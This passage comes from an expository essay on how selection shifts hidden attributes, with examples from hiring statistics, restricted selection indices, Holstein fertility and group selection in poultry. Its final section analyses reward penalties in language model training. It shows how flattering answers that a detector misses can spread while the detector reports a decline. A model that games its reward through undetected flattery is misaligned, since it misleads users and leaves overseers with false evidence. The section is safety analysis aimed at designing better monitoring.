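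The estimated validity also depends on how researchers measure performance. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed data that Hunter had collected outside the Employment Service's programme. Without correction for range restriction, cognitive tests had a validity of 0.49 for hands-on tests of job performance and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to ratings of overall performance.

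### How selection can reverse a correlation

Range restriction on X alone weakens the correlation between X and Y but doesn't change its sign. If selection also responds to Y, a positive correlation among applicants can become negative among those selected. This is *Berkson's paradox*, which the medical statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital data in 1946. People with either of two diseases are more likely to be in hospital, so the diseases can appear related among patients even if they are unrelated in the general population.

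Suppose a firm interviews 100 applicants and hires everyone who has a high test score, seems patient, or both. It doesn't record who seemed patient. The table shows the results for two applicant pools.

| | First pool: applicants | First pool: hired | Second pool: applicants | Second pool: hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, patient | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| High score, impatient | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
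| Low score, patient | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Low score, impatient | 25 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correlation of score and patience | 0 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

In the first pool, score and patience are independent. But low scorers are hired only if they are patient, whereas only half of the high scorers who are hired are patient. Score and patience are therefore negatively correlated among employees, although neither affects the other.

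In the second pool, 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers are patient. Hiring by test score alone would therefore raise the patient share from 50% of applicants to 60% of those hired. But an auditor who studies the employees finds that 60% of the high scorers are patient, compared with 100% of the low scorers, and might warn that hiring by score alone would favor impatient people. Correcting for range restriction makes this mistake slightly worse. The correction assumes that selection used the score alone, so it strengthens the negative correlation between score and patience from −0.40 to −0.43.

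If a firm adds two normally distributed attributes with equal spread and selects the top 20% on the total, any original correlation below 0.64 becomes negative among those selected. A correlation of 0.5 becomes −0.21, and a correlation of zero becomes −0.64. Pearson's formulas can recover the original correlation if the firm recorded the total for everyone, but not if the total included a manager's impression that nobody recorded.

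In 1903, Pearson reasoned that because selection can produce a correlation, we cannot treat every correlation as evidence of a causal link.

### When X and Y were never measured together

Sometimes no one has measured both X and Y in any group, selected or not. A firm might know that its test correlates at 0.7 with school marks, and other researchers might have found a correlation of 0.7 between school marks and diligence. These two correlations do not guarantee that selecting on the test will raise diligence.

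To see what actually follows, let Z be school marks, a the correlation of X with Z, and b the correlation of Y with Z. In standard deviations, we can split each variable into a part that Z predicts and a remainder:

X = aZ + e_X and Y = bZ + e_Y.

The parts predicted by Z contribute ab to the correlation of X and Y. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), and nothing we have measured tells us how they are related to each other. Their covariance can lie anywhere between plus and minus the product of those standard deviations, so

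ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ ρ ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

| Correlation of X with Z | Correlation of Y with Z | Lowest possible correlation of X with Y | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.42 | 0.31 | −0.73 | 0.99 |

Two correlations of 0.7 therefore allow ρ to be just below zero. If the firm hires the top 20% by test score and the variables are jointly normal, the change in average diligence could be anywhere from a fall of 0.03 standard deviations to a rise of 1.40. When a and b are both positive, the sign of ρ is certain only if a² + b² exceeds 1. The last row uses the revised validities of structured interviews and integrity tests, with job performance as Z. An employer who knows only that both predict performance can infer almost nothing about whether people who do well in interviews are honest.

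Researchers sometimes take the middle of the range, ab, as their estimate. That is correct only if X and Y are uncorrelated once we account for Z, and nobody has checked whether they are. Larger samples would give more precise estimates of a and b, but the range between the bounds would remain. The formula also requires both correlations to come from the same population. If one comes from employees and the other from applicants, selection may already have distorted the first.

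### Measuring Y before selection

The most reliable way to avoid these problems is to measure Y in a random sample of the pool before selecting anyone. If individual j in the sample has weight wⱼ, the estimated average after selection is

Σ wⱼYⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

and subtracting the plain average of the sample gives the estimated shift. For a rule that depends only on recorded scores, we can calculate the weights in advance and forecast the shift before the rule takes effect. If managers also rely on unrecorded impressions, we can wait for their decisions and give each sampled person a weight of zero if they were rejected and an equal positive weight if they were accepted. The managers must not see the measurements of Y, or these might influence their choices.

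This method doesn't assume that the relationship is linear or that the scatter around it is constant, and it avoids Berkson's paradox because the sample includes people who will be rejected. It can't show who would apply under a different rule, or whether those selected would then behave differently. Answering those questions requires an experiment like Karlan and Zinman's.

The main limitation is sample size, because unequal weights reduce the information in a sample, as they did under tilting. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

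n_eff = (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ².

The standard error of the estimated average is roughly the standard deviation of Y divided by √n_eff. For a cutoff, n_eff is the number of sampled people who pass. The table shows what to expect from a random sample of 200 when X is normal.

| Selection rule | Effective sample size | Approximate standard error, in standard deviations of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at the top 20% | 40 | 0.16 |
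| Cutoff at the top 1% | 2 | 0.71 |
| Tilt with β = 1 | 74 | 0.12 |
| Tilt with β = 2 | 3.7 | 0.52 |
| Tilt with β = 3 | 0.02 | Not meaningful |

A sample of 200 is enough to detect the effect of mild selection. If the correlation is 0.5, selecting the top 20% shifts average Y by 0.70 standard deviations, which is several times the standard error. But selecting the top 1% leaves only about two people in the selected group.

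Under very strong selection, even the formula for n_eff becomes misleading. The table's values come from the whole population's distribution of weights. Someone who has only the sample must use the weights in it, and the result can never be less than 1. A tilt with β = 3 raises the average X by three standard deviations, so half of the tilted population lies above this new average. A random sample of 200 contains, on average, only 0.3 people that far out. The estimate then depends on whichever high scorers happen to be in the sample, and we can't tell from the calculated n_eff that the people who would get the largest weights are missing.

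If X is easy to measure and Y is hard to measure, we can avoid this problem by measuring X for everyone and Y for two samples. A random sample estimates the average Y before selection. A second sample, in which each person's chance of inclusion is proportional to their weight, estimates the average afterwards. Suppose the firm plans to hire the top 1% of 10,000 applicants by score. By measuring Y in 100 random applicants and in the 100 top scorers, the firm could estimate the shift with a standard error of at most about 0.14 standard deviations, provided that Y varies no more among the top scorers than in the whole pool.

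## How can selection be arranged so that a hidden attribute stays put?

Anyone who has measured Y in a sample of the pool can prevent the shift as well as forecast it. Breeders do this by ranking animals on X minus a multiple of Y, chosen so that selection leaves the average Y unchanged.

### The restricted index

Smith showed in 1936 how to combine several measurements of a plant variety into one score, and Hazel extended the method in 1943 to choosing animals as parents. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, built on both to hold chosen traits still while others improve. With one trait of each kind, the index is

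I = X − bY.

Its covariance with Y is Cov(X, Y) − b · Var(Y), which is zero when

b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y).

This slope comes from regressing X on Y, whereas forecasting uses the regression of Y on X. The index is the part of X that Y doesn't predict. If X and Y are jointly normal, the index is independent of Y, so selecting on it leaves the whole distribution of Y unchanged, including the share of individuals at the extremes. With other distributions, zero covariance guarantees that the mean of Y stays the same only if the selection weight increases linearly with the index. A strict cutoff could still shift Y, as it did with the seedlings.

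Suppose both variables have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so b is 0.5. The index then has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and its covariance with X is also 0.75. Its correlation with X is 0.75 / √0.75 = 0.87, so the gain in X is 13% smaller than under selection on X alone. The next table gives the shifts in standard deviations for a selection intensity of 1.

| Selection on | Gain in X | Shift in Y |
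|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| X − 0.25Y | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| X − 0.5Y | 0.87 | 0 |

Removing almost half of the shift in Y reduces the gain in X by only 3%, and removing the rest reduces it by another 10%. Removing the whole shift leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the gain, so much more is lost when the correlation ρ is high: 56% at ρ = 0.9.

Later versions allow other goals. Rao (1962), in *Problems of selection with restrictions*, required only that the index not correlate negatively with the other attributes, which lets them rise but not fall. Some breeders instead fix in advance the proportions in which several traits should improve, and Itoh and Yamada proved that three published indices for doing this are equivalent.

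Holding Y steady in the next generation requires an index that is uncorrelated with the breeding value for Y, not with Y itself. This can reverse the sign of b. In the earlier poultry flock, heavy birds had strong antibody responses but passed on weak ones. Subtracting 0.30 times the antibody response from weight, both in standard deviations, would keep the selected parents at the flock's average response. But their offspring would fall 3.6 units below it, compared with 2.1 units under selection on weight alone. To keep the offspring's response steady, the farmer has to *add* 0.48 times the antibody response. The gain in weight is then about 86 g per generation instead of 126 g.

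### Working with a noisy measure

Often the only available measure of the hidden attribute contains error:

M = Y + error.

If the error is independent of X and Y, selecting on X − bM can still hold Y exactly still, with the same b as before. The error adds nothing to the covariance between the index and Y. It does add variance to the index, which makes selection on X less accurate. If X and Y have a variance of 1 and the error has variance v, the share of the gain in X that remains is

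(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v).

| Error variance, v | Loss of gain in X if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 43% |

An easy mistake is to treat M as if it were Y and divide by the variance of M instead of the variance of Y. When v = 1, the variance of M is 2, so this gives b = 0.25. The index is then uncorrelated with M, so M stays put, but Y still rises by 0.27 standard deviations at a selection intensity of 1. With the correct b of 0.5, Y stays put and M falls by 0.5. Measuring some individuals twice gives an estimate of the variance of Y without a perfect measure of Y, provided the errors in the two measurements are independent. The covariance of the measurements then equals the variance of Y.

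The method fails when the error in measuring Y is correlated with X. Suppose a firm promotes people for their sales (X) and wants to avoid promoting dishonest ones (Y), but its best salespeople are good at seeming honest in interviews. Sales and dishonesty have a correlation of 0.5, and the error in the interview rating has a covariance of −0.3 with sales. The covariance between sales and *rated* dishonesty is then only 0.2. Even if the firm knows the true variance of dishonesty, it will set b to 0.2. If v = 1, dishonesty will then rise by 0.3 at a selection intensity of 1. If the covariance of the error with sales were −0.5, rated dishonesty would be uncorrelated with sales, so the firm would subtract nothing and dishonesty would rise by the full 0.5.

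### Fertility in dairy cattle

Between 1964 and 2004, the average milk yield of American Holstein cows rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days over the same period. Breeders had selected mainly for production and expected better management to make up for any genetic loss of fertility. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes that expectation as wrong in hindsight.

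The best evidence that the decline in fertility was genetic comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept two lines of Holsteins under the same management since 1964. In the line selected for milk, yield rose and fertility fell much as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line. With only one line of each kind, genetic drift could have contributed, but it would be unlikely to reproduce the national trend so closely.

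Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed. That count alone is weak evidence, because they estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the genome. Better evidence is that variants in those regions that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility, and this negative correlation was stronger there than across the genome as a whole.

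The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes an index that ranks dairy animals by expected profit. The index's main measure of fertility is *daughter pregnancy rate*, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) announced its addition to the index. The weights below come from the history in USDA (2025).

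| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Daughter pregnancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | – | – |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | – |
| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| 2025 | 39% | 12% | 3% |

Other traits, such as health and calving ease, make up the rest. Selecting for a long productive life also favours fertility indirectly, because farmers cull cows that fail to conceive.

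The USDA sets the weights by estimated profit and does not require fertility to stay constant, but the result is close to a restricted index. The correlation between the 2025 index and daughter pregnancy rate is −0.02. The USDA expected a decade of selection on this index to raise genetic merit for milk by about 700 kg per lactation and to lower daughter pregnancy rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

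Guinan (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, reports that Holstein cows' average breeding value for daughter pregnancy rate fell by about 15 points between 1975 and 2010 and then stayed roughly level. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had included fertility in their index since 1994, and *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* describes a rising genetic trend among their Holstein bulls.

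Better management accounts for part of the recovery on farms. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, actual pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000. One reason is timed insemination, in which farmers synchronise the cows' cycles and inseminate them on a schedule. But genes still matter. In herds where farmers treated all cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic merit became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

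Management also distorted the estimates of genetic merit. Farmers wait after a cow calves before they try to breed her again, and the official calculation assumed that everyone waited 50 days. A herd whose owner waited longer therefore looked less fertile. In its *August 2026 Evaluation Changes*, the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) replaced the fixed period with one estimated for each herd and group of lactations. The genetic trend had been downward, but it is upward in the revised model. CDCB (2026) explains that the old model had attributed some long-term changes in management to genetics.

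The old model may have exaggerated the earlier decline too. The USDA treats one point of daughter pregnancy rate as a difference of four days in the time to conceive, so a 15-point loss would mean about 60 extra days. Ma and colleagues report half that delay for an overlapping period, though better management could also have hidden some of the genetic loss.

The revision may not remove every error related to X. If farmers wait longer to breed their highest-yielding cows than their other cows, the highest-yielding cows will still look less fertile than others in the same herd and lactation group. Because waiting periods may differ between individual cows, the USDA moved part of the value of daughter pregnancy rate to a separate measure, the share of inseminations that succeed.

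Fertility is also a very noisy trait. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives a heritability of 4% for daughter pregnancy rate and a genetic correlation of 0.35 between milk yield and days to conception. A bull passes on half his genes, so true differences between bulls account for 1% of the variance among their daughters. A bull needs 99 daughters with records before the error variance in their average is as small as the true variance between bulls. In the simple model above, with milk merit known exactly and 99 daughters per bull, holding days to conception constant would reduce the gain in milk by 12%. The reduction would be 39% with ten daughters per bull and 6% with perfect information on fertility.

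Even a perfect restriction would hold constant only the trait that breeders measure. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* points out that a cow may conceive quickly because she ovulates soon after calving, because her uterus supports pregnancy well, or because she shows strong signs of heat. An index that keeps the pregnancy rate constant could let one of these attributes improve while another deteriorates.

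### Selecting whole cages of hens

Breeders can sometimes keep a harmful trait from spreading, without measuring it, by recording the performance of groups instead of individuals. Hens in shared cages, for example, may peck and kill one another. Suppose an aggressive hen lays ten more eggs a year but causes each of her eight cagemates to lay five fewer. A breeder who selects on each hen's own eggs will favour her, but one who selects on the cage's total will not, because she lowers it by 30.

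Starting in 1982, Muir housed the White Leghorn offspring of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996).

| | Second generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, mortality was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Since the unselected hens were not in shared cages, the experiment can't rule out that conditions in those cages improved over the years. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recount that individual selection from the same original stock made survival worse, with more feather pecking and cannibalism.

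Researchers selected two lines of quail for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method and keeping 16 birds to a cage. The lines differed only in which birds lived together. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other no two did. The method uses relatives' records to estimate each bird's breeding value, so when relatives live together it also takes account of how they affect one another. Weight rose by 1.30 g per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 g in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones.

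The paper's genetic estimates show why the difference was so large. On average, a bird whose own genes add 5 g to its weight lowers the weight of each of its 15 cagemates by about 0.24 g. Their combined loss is 3.7 g, almost three quarters of the apparent gain.

Choosing whole families increases inbreeding and drift, because fewer families contribute to the next generation. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group 20% of the weight in the selection rule would achieve nearly the best possible response. The method also works only on traits whose effects appear in the group's total. A trait that harmed the hens without reducing egg numbers or survival could still spread.

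### Penalising a trait in training

Soubki and colleagues suggest a restricted index for language models, though they did not test it. If training makes an unwanted trait more common, developers could subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ · trait score.

Here λ plays the role of b. A value of λ calculated before training may soon be wrong, because the covariance between reward and trait changes during training. Shared parameters also make λ harder to choose, because the answers that spread a trait when reinforced may not be the ones that show it.

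A more serious objection is that developers can penalise only what a detector finds. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 equally likely answers flatter the user, and the detector catches 80 of them. The task reward triples the weight of flattering answers relative to the rest, and the penalty divides the weight of the detected ones by six.

| | Flattery caught | Flattery missed | All flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
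| Before training | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Task reward only | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Task reward and penalty | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| The same, with selection twice as strong | 1.8% | 16.4% | 18.2% |

In the third row, the penalty keeps flattery from becoming more common, but the detector now misses 60% of it instead of 20%. With stronger selection, flattery nearly doubles even though the detector shows a steep fall. No penalty on this detector could then keep flattery below 16.7%, because the flattering answers it misses are enough to reach that level. The penalty still helps, because without it half of all answers would be flattering.

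Flattering answers that the detector misses spread because flattery earns reward. The penalty does nothing to stop them, but it also doesn't make them more common relative to honest answers. In a real model, shared parameters could change this in either direction. Penalising obvious flattery might also discourage subtle flattery, or it might teach the model whatever distinguishes the flattery that the detector misses. We can't tell which effect is larger from the arithmetic of reweighting.

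Developers therefore can't use the training detector to judge the penalty. They need a second detector whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, or people who check a random sample of answers. Soubki and colleagues propose monitoring the model's internal activity as an extra check, but warn that the relevant pattern may move as the model changes. Such a check is most informative if it doesn't influence the reward. Discarding training runs that fail the check also selects on it, but much more weakly than including it in the reward would. Keeping the best of ten runs makes any kind of run at most ten times as likely, whereas the reward acts at every step of training.

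### Weaker selection or a different starting pool

Weaker selection requires no measure of Y, but it is an inefficient way to limit the shift in Y when X and Y are jointly normal. Halving the shift in Y means giving up half the gain in X, while a well-chosen index can remove almost half the shift while giving up 3% of that gain. Weaker selection is more attractive when the harm comes mainly from extreme selection, as with the seedlings or heavy-tailed error. In the flattery example, it also keeps the penalty effective, because the missed answers have less opportunity to multiply.

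The other option is to change the pool before selection begins. Since a language model gives every answer some probability, developers can make a trait rare but can't eliminate it. If the flattering share starts at 0.1% instead of 10%, a round of selection that triples its weight raises it to only 0.3%. But five such rounds would bring it to about 20%, so under strong selection a better starting pool only delays the shift.

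If developers use the same imperfect detector to remove flattering answers from the pool, the 20 it misses remain among 920, and training multiplies them just as it would under an extremely large penalty. Adding new examples avoids that problem, but as with the call centre's new applicants, it can change the relation between X and Y. Developers would then have to measure that relation again before choosing b or λ.
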